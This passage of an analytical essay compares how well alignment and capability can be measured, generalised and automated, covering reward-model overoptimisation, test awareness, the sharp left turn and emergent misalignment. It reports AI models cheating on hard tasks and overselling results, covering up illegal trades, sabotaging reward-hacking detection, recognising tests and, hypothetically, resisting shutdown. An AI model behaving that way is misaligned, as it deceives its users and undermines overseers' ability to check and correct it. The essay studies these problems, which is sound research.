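But the loss measured agreement with the contractors, which was not quite what the researchers wanted. During training, the contractors put helpfulness first when it conflicted with other aims, but in the final evaluation they put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because the researchers really cared about those. The researchers also tried asking the contractors whether an answer was potentially harmful, but gave up because this took too much speculation about how people would use the answer.

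Honesty was even harder to measure, because that requires comparing what a model says with what it believes, and nobody knew how to read a model's beliefs. The researchers instead measured whether the model's statements were true. A model that repeats a mistake it has learned fails this test, even though it may be honest, and a model that says something true while believing it false passes.

Even a well-defined loss could be a poor guide to which answers people preferred. Before the preference training, InstructGPT learned from example answers that people had written. Its loss on unseen examples was lowest after one pass through the data, but people liked its answers better after more passes.

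### Training too hard on the score

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far developers can train a language model against a reward model before the real quality of its answers suffers. Asking people at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the gold model, in place of human judges. They had it choose the better answer in 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those choices. Finally, they optimised a language model's answers against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

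They used reinforcement learning and also a simpler method called best-of-$n$, in which the language model writes $n$ answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. To measure how far either method had moved the model from its original behaviour, they used the KL divergence. It is zero if nothing has changed, and it grows as the model favours answers that it would once have written only rarely. For best-of-$n$ it is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, or about 5.9 nats for the best of 1,000 answers. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold scores:

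$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The constant $\alpha$ mostly controls the early gains, and $\beta$ how strongly the proxy's mistakes later pull the score down. Both can depend on the reward model's size and training data. With invented values of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, best-of-$n$ would give these results:

| Answers to choose from | $d$ | Gold score |
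|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| About 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| About 150 | 2 | 1.00 |
| About 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| About 24 million | 4 | 0 |

The proxy's score keeps rising throughout, so a developer who could see only that score would think the model was still improving. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

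One example is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of ten answers, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest. Out of 100, its top answer was one about a tornado, which the gold model scored far lower than the sponge. Out of 30,000, its top answer was one about a pothole. The gold model scored that slightly higher than the sponge, so its scores were evidently imperfect too.

Gao and colleagues consider several reasons why a higher proxy score may not mean higher quality. If the proxy equals true quality plus random noise, picking the highest score partly selects for noise. When quality and noise vary equally, only half of the apparent gain is real. Under their assumptions, this would make progress slower than it looks but could not make quality fall. They think quality falls mainly because the reward model is scoring answers unlike those it was trained on. For example,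 if longer answers were always better in its training data, it may keep rewarding length after extra words stop helping.

Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced over-optimisation. Weak evidence also suggested that reward models with the same loss on new comparisons resist it equally well, whatever their size or amount of training data. If that held generally, it would count against premise 3, because developers could lower the loss on comparisons and expect better-behaved models, much as they lower the loss on text and expect more capable ones.

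### Whether a better reward model is enough

Later work gives less reason to trust the preference loss. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the language model trained with it. Reward models with similar accuracy could produce language models that performed quite differently. One likely reason, according to *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), is that researchers usually measure accuracy on a fixed set of answers, but during training the reward model scores new answers from a language model that keeps changing.

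*CriticHack* (2026) cites a more general result by Fluri and colleagues (2025) that a low prediction error does not guarantee a good outcome after optimisation. Suppose a reward model gives its highest score to one terrible kind of answer, which the language model writes once in 10,000 attempts. The mistake barely affects the average loss. But best-of-n sampling would select the terrible answer whenever it appeared, which would be about 0.1% of the time with 10 samples and about 63% of the time with 10,000. A similar problem arises in measuring capability, where a rare but decisive token hardly changes the average loss. The problem is worse with a reward model, because optimising against it makes the rare answer more common.

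The obvious fixes help only partly. Developers can combine several reward models, but *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that this doesn't eliminate reward hacking, because all the models share some failures. Developers can also train directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found over-optimisation there too, and Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted it well. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across methods and model sizes.

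More human judgements help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They also proved, for a simplified setting, that the best achievable gain grows roughly as:

$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\ K)}$$

Here $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is how far training may move the model, measured by KL divergence. If $K$ is smaller than $\ln M$, the developer could safely train further. If $\ln M$ is smaller, further training risks over-optimisation, and only more comparisons can raise the limit. Doubling the gain then requires multiplying $\ln M$ by four, so a developer with a thousand comparisons would need a trillion.

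The formula fitted the data closely, with an $R^2$ of 0.992 in the main experiment. Growth proportional to $\ln M$ fitted almost as well (0.990), so the exact shape is uncertain, but growth proportional to $M$ fitted badly (0.571). Alignment training therefore has its own scaling laws, which developers can use to decide when to stop training, so premise 3 understates what is possible.

Outside such experiments, developers have no gold model. To see the peak, they would need a better judge than the one used in training, and if they had one, they would train on it. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that in practice developers evaluate a reward model by looking at the language model it produces, using human approval, the same signal that trained the reward model. If people can't see a flaw in an answer, they will miss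 it in both training and evaluation.

Developers can also collect new judgements as the model changes. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculated that the benefit grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so four rounds would bring twice the benefit of two. More rounds would not remove the loss from random noise or correct mistakes that people keep making. Their experiment also left out the gap between what people choose and what they want. They give the example of an earlier robotic hand that learned from human feedback only to look as if it was grasping a ball. Their models were also too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, so they warn that the curves may not hold for more capable systems.

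### Whether reality corrects wrong values

Yudkowsky has a more general argument for premise 3. When an AI has a false belief, its predictions fail and training corrects it, but he argues that nothing comparable happens to wrong values. For example, if an AI overestimates how much weight a bridge can bear, its prediction will be wrong when the bridge falls. But an AI can predict the fall correctly without caring about the people on the bridge.

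Critics reply that reality affects a model in training only through the loss, and that developers can put values into the loss too. If half of the training examples reward good conduct, training penalizes a model as much for bad conduct as for a factual error. Yudkowsky answers that the loss does correct the model, but it doesn't capture what people want, since a model can also raise its ratings by deceiving the raters.

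In a related exchange, a defender of his view added that skills support one another in a way that values do not. Whatever makes an AI better at one video game tends to make it better at others, but does not make it care about the goal its developers intended. An AI with an unrelated goal might also work out that pleasing its developers is useful for now, and it would then get the same reward as one that shared their goal. The critic answered that feedback becomes more fine-grained as a model improves. For instance, a model that had learned never to lie would lose reward for refusing to lie to protect someone from murderers, and so would learn the exception.

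The critics are right that training updates a model's parameters in the same way whether it corrects a fact or a preference. The important difference is where the right answer comes from. A record of yesterday's weather can correct a forecast that no human could have made. But if a model gives subtly self-serving advice and the rater doesn't notice, there is no record to correct it.

This difference only roughly matches the one between alignment and capability. Pre-training rewards a model for predicting a popular misconception when people are likely to write it, so the loss can leave false statements uncorrected. Running a company well is a capability, but nobody can score it quickly. Some alignment failures, such as deleting files without permission, leave a clear record. Yudkowsky's argument is strongest for the alignment failures that people can't detect, which are also the ones for which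 premise 3 most depends on it.

### Wentworth and Turner on feedback

The alignment researchers John Wentworth and Alex Turner disagreed about what follows from such flaws. Wentworth argued that every available feedback signal for alignment is a poor proxy, including whatever developers use to notice that another signal has failed. He concluded that aligning a powerful optimiser must rest on something fundamentally different from feedback, but he did not claim that alignment is impossible.

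Turner replied that a reward doesn't have to be safe to maximise, because it is used to change how the model thinks. He pointed out that people learn from rewards in their brains but generally don't make those rewards their goal. If an AI says that it hates dogs and then denies having said so, and its developers penalise the denial, training weakens whatever reasoning produced the denial. The AI might learn to be honest where a human would lie, or it might learn something quite alien. Turner's question is which rewards reliably produce which habits of thought.

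Another participant argued that if training works well enough, it should find a system that pursues high feedback, since such a system would score best. Turner denied that this follows.

Part of the disagreement was over the word "feedback". Wentworth explained that he meant whatever people ultimately look at to judge how well an AI is doing, which need not be the reward used in training. After they talked in person, Turner accepted that developers can't solve alignment just by watching whether an AI behaves well and adjusting the process, without some theory to interpret what they see. He still objected to the claim that human approval would "obviously" fail as a reward.

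The remaining disagreement is about whether training on a flawed reward will usually produce a system that exploits the flaws. Gao and colleagues' experiments bear on this, though they used small models. Best-of-$n$ picks the output with the highest proxy score, so Wentworth's worry applies to it directly. Reinforcement learning works in the way Turner describes, by strengthening some behaviour and weakening the rest. Yet the gold score peaked and then fell with both methods, and the relation between proxy and gold scores was similar. A flawed reward can therefore make a model worse even if the model doesn't want reward. But quality did improve before the peak, so a reward that is unsafe to maximise can still be useful if developers stop in time. Turner's approach needs a way of knowing when to stop, which again raises Wentworth's question about how people notice problems.

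One participant was more hopeful about human judgement, arguing that people are inconsistent mainly in borderline cases and would reliably say they don't want to be killed. The participant added that AI assistants could help people understand what a plan would do. Wentworth replied that such help is enough only if exposing a deception is easier than carrying it out in nearly every case, because a hostile system would look for the exceptions. He thought real contests between deceivers and investigators show plenty of exceptions.

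### How developers test finished models

Developers also measure alignment after training. They publish many of the results in system cards, which accompany new models and describe how they were tested. A typical test measures how often a model deceives someone, cheats or exceeds its permissions in an invented situation where it could. In an automated audit, another AI system plays the user or sets up the situation, and an AI grader reads the transcript. Developers can therefore run thousands of tests and compare one model with the next, so premise 3 is wrong if it means that nobody can quantify a model's conduct.

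Alignment scores are harder to interpret than capability scores. If a model solves a new and difficult mathematics problem, it has the ability to solve it, unless it cheated or had seen the answer. If a model behaves well in an alignment test, it may be aligned, or it may have noticed that it was being tested. Unlike capability tests, alignment tests are therefore more informative when the model fails.

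Tests can miss rare failures even if the model does not detect that it is being tested. If it behaves well in all of 1,000 independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a model that handled a million tasks a day would fail about 3,000 of them.

Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, reported that the rate at which a model recognised tests rose from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental run. Such a rise could distort results. If a model misbehaved in 10% of situations but never when it recognised a test, researchers would measure misbehaviour in 9.8% of tests at the lower recognition rate and 7.9% at the higher. If it recognised 90% of tests, they would measure 1%, even though its behaviour outside tests had not changed.

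Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* compares the published system cards of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, with experience of using the models for long and difficult work. A reader of the system cards would expect the models to be very well aligned. In practice they often oversold their work, played down problems and claimed to have finished when they had skipped the harder parts. On very hard tasks they quite commonly cheated without making this clear. When the user asked directly whether they had followed all the instructions, they typically admitted at once that they had not.

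The essay suggests several reasons for the difference. Its author's tasks were unusually hard and open-ended, Anthropic may have tuned the models too closely to its own measures, and commercial incentives may have encouraged the company to understate the problems. The evidence is mostly one person's experience, and it is often unclear whether a model was being misleading or couldn't do the work. The author suspects that training had rewarded the appearance of success on tasks that were hard to grade. This would be over-optimisation again, with a grader in place of a reward model. The essay doesn't attribute the behaviour to hidden goals or deliberate sabotage.

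It reports that a separate copy of the model could review straightforward work reasonably well, but misleading write-ups sometimes convinced this reviewer that a failed task had succeeded. Occasionally this happened even when the reviewer's instructions named the exact kind of cheating to look for. Its ratings could also be a surprisingly poor guide to real progress, because runs that cheated achieved less but looked better. An AI grader in an automated audit could make the same mistakes, although it has an advantage if the auditors built the situation themselves and know what happened.

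Redwood Research expects some of this to improve quickly, with about a 70% chance that the behaviour will be greatly reduced within a year on tasks like those the essay's author was using AI for. It considers similar behaviour very likely to persist on tasks where human experts often disagree and checking the work is hardly easier than doing it. As with the flawed capability benchmarks, progress depends on whether somebody can check the result, and developers have a commercial reason to fix the problems their customers notice.

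### A release that tests stopped

Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what its users had authorised.

This is evidence against a strong version of premise 3. OpenAI measured something that clearly belongs to alignment, and the result was convincing enough to stop a very valuable product. But training had not prevented the failure, even though the company had strong reasons to prevent it. Detecting a fault is also easier than removing it, and this fault was probably among the easier ones to detect, since people can check a log of the systems a model used against the ones its instructions allowed. No such log would reveal that a model's advice was slightly dishonest.

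OpenAI could train the model on the situations where it failed. The model's score would almost certainly improve, but OpenAI would then need new tests to find out whether it had learned to respect limits or only to recognise those situations. Capability researchers have the same problem when a benchmark leaks into training data, but they can usually write new problems. Alignment researchers have to invent situations that a capable model cannot distinguish from real work, and this gets harder as models get better at recognising tests.

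## Whether good behaviour carries over to new situations as well as skill does

Developers can't train a model on every situation it will meet, so its safety depends partly on generalisation, meaning how far its trained behaviour carries over to new kinds of situations. Low loss doesn't determine how well a model generalises. As Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues point out in *You Are What You Eat* (2025), two networks can do equally well on their training data but compute their answers in essentially different ways, and then behave differently on new data. This applies to skill as much as to values. Premise 4, that lower loss doesn't produce alignment as a by-product, would be stronger if values tended to fail in new situations where skill carries over.

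Pessimists often use the slogan "capabilities generalise further than alignment". It could mean that a model learns real honesty, then loses it in unfamiliar situations while keeping its skill. It could also mean that training intended to teach both honesty and skill teaches only skill, and nobody finds out until the situation changes.

### Why errors of skill might correct themselves

The Goodfire post, which supplied much of the argument that capable AI is easier to build than aligned AI, gives two main reasons to believe this. One is its claim that faulty training usually still teaches a model some skill but can favour the wrong values.

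The other reason is that a model can correct some of what it has learned wrong. Suppose a model has picked up the habit of starting its answers to logarithm problems with a 2. When it uses a wrong logarithm in a program, the program crashes or gives absurd results. A model whose goal is a working program will look for the mistake and rely less on the habit next time, without help from its developers. If 10% of its first answers are wrong, but it catches nine out of ten of them and tries again each time, only about 1% of its final answers will be wrong.

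Suppose that raters rewarded flattery, so the model learned to value both being nice and making people depend on it. It may notice the second desire, but that desire doesn't cause an obvious failure like a program crash. Its response depends on what it already wants. It might give up the flattery, give up the niceness, or combine them into something new. It might also want to have whatever values its developers intended, but they would first have to instill that desire.

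The post describes the same difference in people. A student whose adrenaline rises during a maths exam tries to calm down, because panic gets in the way of something the student wants. But few people who use contraception try to make themselves want as many descendants as possible.

This is a good argument that the two kinds of error differ, but it has limits. Mistakes of skill get corrected only where their results are visible, so a model that misjudges companies' long-term prospects may go on misjudging them. And if a model's values are mostly good, letting it revise them to fit what it already values could improve them. A model that valued honesty a lot and flattery a little would have a reason to drop the flattery. So the result depends heavily on how good the values are when the revision starts.

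Pre-training may help good behaviour carry over to new situations. In a discussion of these ideas, one participant suggested that a model that has learned to predict human writing probably already represents human values fairly well. The participant thought it was harder to connect this knowledge to the model's actions, and suspected that current training mostly teaches many special cases instead.

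### The sharp left turn

The slogan became well known through an earlier prediction in Soares's *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He wrote that some AI would eventually become good at fields far from its training, such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, and that its alignment would fail at the same moment. He called this the "sharp left turn".

He imagines a company that has trained its systems to follow instructions in video games, let operators remove them from a game, and answer moral questions correctly. The company concludes that alignment was easy. Then the systems' abilities jump. They still avoid convincing themselves that bad outcomes are unlikely, as they were trained to, because accurate beliefs are useful everywhere. But they no longer accept shutdown, because it would now get in the way of whatever they are pursuing.

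Soares's explanation is that many kinds of training teach the same lessons about forming accurate beliefs and making good plans, so capable systems end up thinking in similar ways. But this kind of thinking can serve almost any goal, and he sees no comparable force drawing systems towards the goals developers want.

Soares said in advance that models' success at answering moral questions would not reassure him, since a system can know the right answer without caring about it. He also admitted that, inconveniently for his view, most of the advance warning he expected was evidence people had already seen. This makes his prediction hard to test, because until a system's alignment fails, it may look exactly like a system whose alignment will last.

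### Whether evolution is a fair comparison

Soares could point to only one real case, human evolution, which favoured people who left more descendants but didn't make them want as many as possible.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argued that this happened for reasons that don't apply to AI. Animals learn a great deal during their lives, but nearly all of it disappears when they die, and the genes they pass on change very slowly. Human culture let people hand down some of what they had learned. Pope estimates the effect by supposing that a brain makes two learning updates a second over a generation of 20 years, or about 630 million seconds:

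$$2 \times 6.3\times 10^{8} \approx 1.3 \times 10^{9}$$

That is over a billion updates for every step of evolution. Even if only one ten-thousandth of what people learned survived in their culture, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as evolution.

AI developers have no comparable waste to remove, because they put most of their compute into training one large model rather than training millions of small ones and deleting them. Pope compares drawing lessons from evolution to studying a car company whose cars exploded because it used landmines as hubcaps. To repeat what happened in evolution, a developer would have to build a system with its own internal learning process that made no reference to human values, give that process billions of times as much optimisation as the training that created it had, and let it run unsupervised.

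Pope also denies that contraception is an example of trained values failing in a new environment. Each person's brain learns afresh from the rewards and surprises of one lifetime. On this view, modern people are the product of a new training run in a new environment, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how an already trained system would act there.

Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, objected that this standard would rule out most historical comparisons, because people could dismiss any past case whose mechanism they understood and did not find in AI. That seems a fair objection to the claim that evolution provides no evidence at all, but Pope gives good reasons to treat evolution as weak evidence about how suddenly AI will improve. Soares's argument that good thinking can serve any goal doesn't depend on the analogy with evolution, so neither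 point affects it.

Pope accepts that AI could still improve very quickly if AI systems sped up AI research or gathered their own training data. He expects alignment methods to mostly keep working after such jumps because they kept working after earlier ones. For instance, feedback training developed for models built under the old rule for splitting compute between model size and training data should work about as well on models built under the Chinchilla rule, even though the researchers who discovered that rule weren't trying to keep alignment methods working. One reader replied that these were small advances, and that the alignment methods were weak and only had to change models slightly. The reader added that jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, show that the methods don't work especially well even now.

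### Why values might generalise further than skill

Millidge (2024), in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, argues against the slogan that capabilities generalize further than alignment. His central point is that judging outcomes is easier than bringing them about. Checking a proof usually takes less work than finding one, and young children know what they want, even in new situations, long before they are good at getting it.

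He sees the same pattern in AI. The reward model in feedback training is often a small addition to a language model, which suggests that the language model already represents most of what people like. People talk about their values all the time, so pre-training has plenty of material to learn them from. A cautious system can also assume that outcomes it is unsure about are bad and avoid them, but there is no such simple rule for acting skilfully when unsure.

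Ramana Kumar's 2022 list of arguments on both sides includes several more of this kind:

- Alignment may require only a pointer to knowledge that the model already has. Training GPT-3 cost millions of dollars, while fine-tuning it to summarise text cost only thousands.
- Overseers can use capable models to help them supervise other models. They can also look inside a model and test it in simulated situations, which gives them an advantage over it.
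- Companies will work hard on every valuable field, so abilities may grow gradually. Developers could then correct their alignment methods on slightly weaker models before relying on them for stronger ones.

Judging isn't always the easier task, though. A programmer might write a large system in a month, while proving that nobody can break into it could take years. Working out whether an action will do more good than harm is often hard in the same way. Millidge also concedes that a model could exploit faults in a weaker reward model, as happened in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

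Millidge makes it seem unlikely that capable AI will misunderstand human values. A bigger problem is that it might understand them and not care, like a con artist, which is what Soares predicted. Millidge says he doesn't fully understand how developers could instil values in the parts of an agent that act without explicit planning.

*Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* (2025) tries to close this gap with evidence about how models act. In one test, a model playing a stock trader received a tip about a merger while colleagues told it how much they were counting on it. The model traded illegally and then covered it up. The post interprets this as an attempt to please its managers, because the behaviour's frequency fell close to 0% when instructions strongly discouraged it and rose close to 100% when they strongly encouraged it. In another experiment, researchers trained a model against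 a lie detector that read its internal activity, and its rate of lying fell from 25% to 5%. The post also argues that models' written reasoning is mostly honest and has never shown them scheming to take over the world, although their training data contain the idea.

Readers replied with examples of worse behaviour. In Anthropic's own tests, Claude Opus 4.5 cheated on impossible programming tasks 35% of the time, even when the prompt told it to report the problem rather than write code just to pass the tests. Another reader had asked a model for quotations from a scanned document and received invented ones that looked like exactly what the reader wanted. Some people in the discussion called this hallucination, and others lying. The 35% figure is harder to dismiss as a mistake because the instructions were clear. It suggests that telling a model what its users want works well against some kinds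 of misconduct but much less well against others.

### Learning with and without supervision

Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, thinks that whether good behaviour carries over as well as skill depends on how an AI learns. In his example, a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics without receiving any new data, because they would think of ideas, keep the ones that made sense and build on those. AI systems can already learn this way in chess and formal proof, where a program checks their results. People can also do it in fields without such a program, by judging whether ideas fit together.

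A system that learns like this changes its own situation and discovers options that nobody considered during its training. Byrnes illustrates the danger with a story in which a demigod called Ev designs human beings 100,000 years ago and wants them to pass on their genes. She gives them a taste for sugar, a dislike of injury and an interest in exploring, tests them in prehistoric Africa, and is satisfied with the results. When she returns today, she finds ice cream, video games and birth control. People still have the drives she gave them, but satisfy those drives in ways she never imagined. The story is closer to AI training than natural selection is, because Ev designs the drives and each brain then learns for itself.

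Byrnes expects skill to carry over to new situations more reliably than values do, drawing on Yudkowsky's argument that reality corrects false beliefs but not wrong values. But if people take part in every round of discovery, they can say what they think of each new option as it comes up, and then Millidge's argument applies. For example, someone can firmly oppose making a super-plague without knowing how to make one.

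Byrnes therefore expects values to hold up well under close supervision and is pessimistic about systems that learn on their own. He thought the public models of early 2025 could hardly learn in this open-ended way, so their good behaviour was weak evidence about systems that could. One commenter answered that developers give models a far more detailed account of human values than Ev gave people, including court judgments, philosophy books and millions of anecdotes that include other people's reactions. The commenter added that if abilities grow slowly, developers can fix what is missing in each generation. Byrnes replied that he was describing a change that hadn't happened yet, and that it could be dangerous even if it took years.

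GPT-6 Astra has since shown part of this ability on ARC-AGI-3, though it never had to carry lessons from one game to the next. Gwern argued that human checking takes up a larger share of the time as AI agents get faster, so whether future systems get close supervision is partly an economic question.

### How narrow training changes a model's character

Experiments since 2025 show that a little training on one kind of task can change a model's behaviour in many others. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. In later conversations unrelated to code, the model sometimes gave malicious advice or said that AI should enslave humans. About 20% of its answers to a set of selected questions were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. The effect disappeared when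 the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code could be just as insecure in both cases, so the change apparently came from what writing it implied about the assistant.

MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic found something similar with reward hacking. They gave a model documents that described ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks where the cheats worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also became more deceptive. When they asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Safety training on ordinary chats made it behave well in chats, but much of the misbehaviour remained when it worked as an agent.

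They found three remedies: preventing the cheating, using more varied safety training, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. A model given this permission still cheated, but its wider misalignment fell by 75% to 90%. *Alignment will happen by default* suggests that cheating normally leads a model to see itself as bad, but not when cheating is allowed. *Will LLM alignment scale to general AI alignment?* quotes an OpenAI employee who saw the result as a serious reason to think alignment is solvable. The essay calls the result hopeful but notes that the remedy might not carry over if future AI systems aren't language models.

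Harmless training data can lead to bad behaviour. In an interview with the researcher Owain Evans, Qureshi (2026) describes a model trained on facts about someone's preferences, such as their favourite soup and composer. The facts would have passed even a very thorough safety check, but they fitted Adolf Hitler, and the model began to identify as him.

Good conduct can also spread. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They generated difficult conversations in 12 fields to teach 15 traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction. In one, a user writing about a food supplement can't find a medical study the assistant cited, and the assistant should withdraw the claim. These conversations made up 5% of one model's reinforcement learning data. They trained a comparison model on ordinary data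 alone, using the same amount of compute.

The first model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations that others had built separately, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points. The gain was statistically significant on 30 of them, and the model did significantly worse on three. In a stricter test, the extra 5% covered only health, and the model still improved on 17 evaluations outside health, including tests of cheating in code and deceptive reasoning. The model trained in all the fields also kept more of its good behaviour when the researchers later fine-tuned it to give bad medical advice, though they haven't established why.

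Optimists can cite these results as evidence that values spread to new fields much as skill does, and that developers don't have to teach good conduct one case at a time. But flaws spread too, pessimists can reply, and a small mistake in the data can affect a model's behaviour almost everywhere. None of these experiments shows a model's values improving on their own.

A model's alignment is also less consistent across tests than its capability. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared how a range of OpenAI models ranked on many alignment tests. The average rank correlation between two tests was only 0.107, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. That is higher than chance would explain, but low enough to suggest that a model can do well on one kind of alignment test and badly on another. Capability seems more consistent, since models that are good at mathematics tend to be good at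 programming too.

Premise 4 therefore needs a qualification. Lowering the loss on human text seems to teach a model what people value, which makes good conduct easier to train. But it also teaches the model about bad characters, so later training has to get the model to act like a good one.

### Whether the hard cases have arrived

Hubinger (2025) argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that current models haven't yet tested the difficult part of alignment. People can still find out what a model is doing by reading the record, with another model's help if it is long. The misaligned characters that training has produced by accident have been easy to catch because they wrote out their bad reasoning and misbehaved in invented scenarios. Hubinger wants models to behave well for the right reasons, so that people can trust them in situations nobody can check. Training that removes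 all visible misalignment might still leave hidden misalignment.

One reply is that researchers have already learned something about the hard part. Many pessimists before 2020 expected artificial intelligence to pursue its goals ruthlessly, but language models turned out to be more like a multitude of people. On this view, training on long tasks will make models pursue goals harder, but they will stay mostly good because pre-training makes good characters easy to reach and earlier aligned models can help train later ones.

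The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is some evidence against this reply, since agents that attack another company to learn how a test is scored are fairly ruthless. But it doesn't show that Hubinger's hard cases are already occurring, because investigators could still work out what the agents had done and roughly why.

Tasks that are hard to check may be closer to what Hubinger has in mind. Redwood Research reports that models often seem to barely try on such tasks, especially conceptual writing. If a model produces a weak philosophical argument, a reader may not be able to tell whether it lacked the skill or didn't try.

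## Which kind of research AI can automate first

A developer in that reader's position would struggle to train the model to write better arguments. This is a serious problem if the arguments are about alignment, because AI companies hope to hand much of their alignment research to AI systems. They hope to do the same with capability research. Some people who call capability the easier problem mean that AI will be able to take over capability research before alignment research.

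Which kind of research AI speeds up first matters because alignment research has a deadline. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* (Jan Wehner, 2026) describes a scenario in which AI makes capability research ten times as fast in 2030 but does not speed up alignment research much until 2032. In those two years, capability would advance about as far as it would in twenty years at today's pace. If AI sped up alignment research first, researchers might solve the main alignment problems before anyone needed the solutions.

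### Three ways to judge research

Developers can automate a task more easily if they can tell good work from bad, because they can then train a model on those judgements, or at least notice when the model fails and change something. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith therefore sorts research by how people evaluate it.

| Kind of research | How people judge it | Example from capability | Example from alignment |
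|---|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | They check whether a clear metric improved | Lowering the loss on internet text | Lowering a model's measured rate of flattery |
| Normal science | They compare ideas with experiments, or check the mathematics | Working out why a training method failed | Finding out what training on insecure code does to a model's character |
| Conceptual research | They think about it and argue | Making an overall plan for building general AI | Deciding whether a safety plan covers every serious danger |

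The third category depends on how people can check the work, not on how much insight it takes. Einstein's theory of relativity was a major conceptual advance, but Carlsmith counts it as normal science because physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions.

Capability and alignment research both include all three kinds of research, but in different proportions. Capability researchers have many metrics, but they also need scientific judgement to choose experiments and interpret the results. Alignment researchers have some metrics and do a lot of normal science, but more of their work is conceptual than in capability research.

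Carlsmith expects normal science in alignment to be about as easy to evaluate as physics or biology. In some ways it is easier, because researchers can look inside a model and repeat experiments at computer speed. These experiments also often need less compute than capability experiments. He worries most about conceptual alignment research, since people have a poor record of settling disagreements about philosophy, politics and predictions of the distant future.

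Carlsmith suggests using normal science to make progress on conceptual research. For example, developers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data. Physicists who don't know string theory could then try to reproduce those results with the model's help and a method for checking its work. If they usually reached the right answers, the method would have worked in a field where they could not judge the answers themselves. Automated researchers could run thousands of such tests. The plan is promising, but it is hardest to carry out in philosophy, where developers most need it, because philosophy has few agreed answers to test against. Carlsmith replies that philosophers at least agree fairly often about what counts as a good argument.

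### Feedback that nobody can safely collect

One reader of Carlsmith's essay gave two more reasons to expect capability research to be easier to automate. The first is that developers can eventually check capability against fairly objective measures, such as how much money AI earns, but can check alignment only with human judgement, which may be wrong. The second is that capability research can recover from almost any failure, because a company whose training run goes wrong loses some money and tries again. There may be no second attempt if a mistake in alignment research lets a dangerous system loose. Carlsmith basically agreed and said that capability research may well be inherently easier to automate.

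Revenue is a slow measure of a research idea, and a noisy one because sales also depend on prices and marketing. A company could not use it to compare a hundred small changes to a training method, but revenue is still useful as a final check on faster measures. If a company's models keep scoring better on benchmarks but customers stop paying for them, the company will learn that the benchmarks no longer measure what customers value.

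Charlie Griffin develops the point about failure in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*. Researchers in any field have to trade off how direct a test is against how safe it is. Giving a new drug to patients shows directly whether it works, but may kill them. Testing it on cells in a dish is safe, but may not predict its effect on patients.

Griffin argues that even fairly direct tests are safe enough to run in capability research. A research idea is hard to judge in isolation, but a good one eventually raises benchmark scores, and a bad one does little harm. But the most direct test of an alignment method would be to build a superintelligence with it and see whether a catastrophe follows. The safe alternatives are weak. If developers reward an AI for alignment research that looks good to human reviewers, it may learn only to write research that looks good.

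Griffin's claim is only about the danger of collecting feedback. Automated capability research could still produce a dangerous system even if every test along the way was harmless. The argument also allows that some alignment tasks may have feedback that is both safe and fairly direct. Griffin considers whether such tasks exist a central question, and experiments can partly answer it.

### Scores for ten fields

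Wehner tried to turn considerations like these into a forecast. He rated five fields of safety research and five of capability research on seven factors, from 1 to 10, with higher ratings where AI should speed up the field more. Each field's overall score is a weighted average:

$$S = \frac{\sum_f w_f\, s_f}{\sum_f w_f}$$

Here $s_f$ is the field's rating on factor $f$, and $w_f$ is that factor's weight. The quality of feedback and whether the field is short of labour or short of compute each have a weight of 2.5. The need for insight has a weight of 1.5, and the length of tasks has a weight of 1. Companies' incentives (0.5), the risk that a misaligned AI would sabotage the work (0.4) and the supply of training data (0.2) count for less.

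The labour-or-compute factor concerns how much a field would gain from extra workers, while most of the others, such as feedback and insight, concern whether AI could do the work at all. The last column below therefore shows the scores recalculated without the labour-or-compute factor.

| Field | Feedback quality | Overall score | Score without labour or compute |
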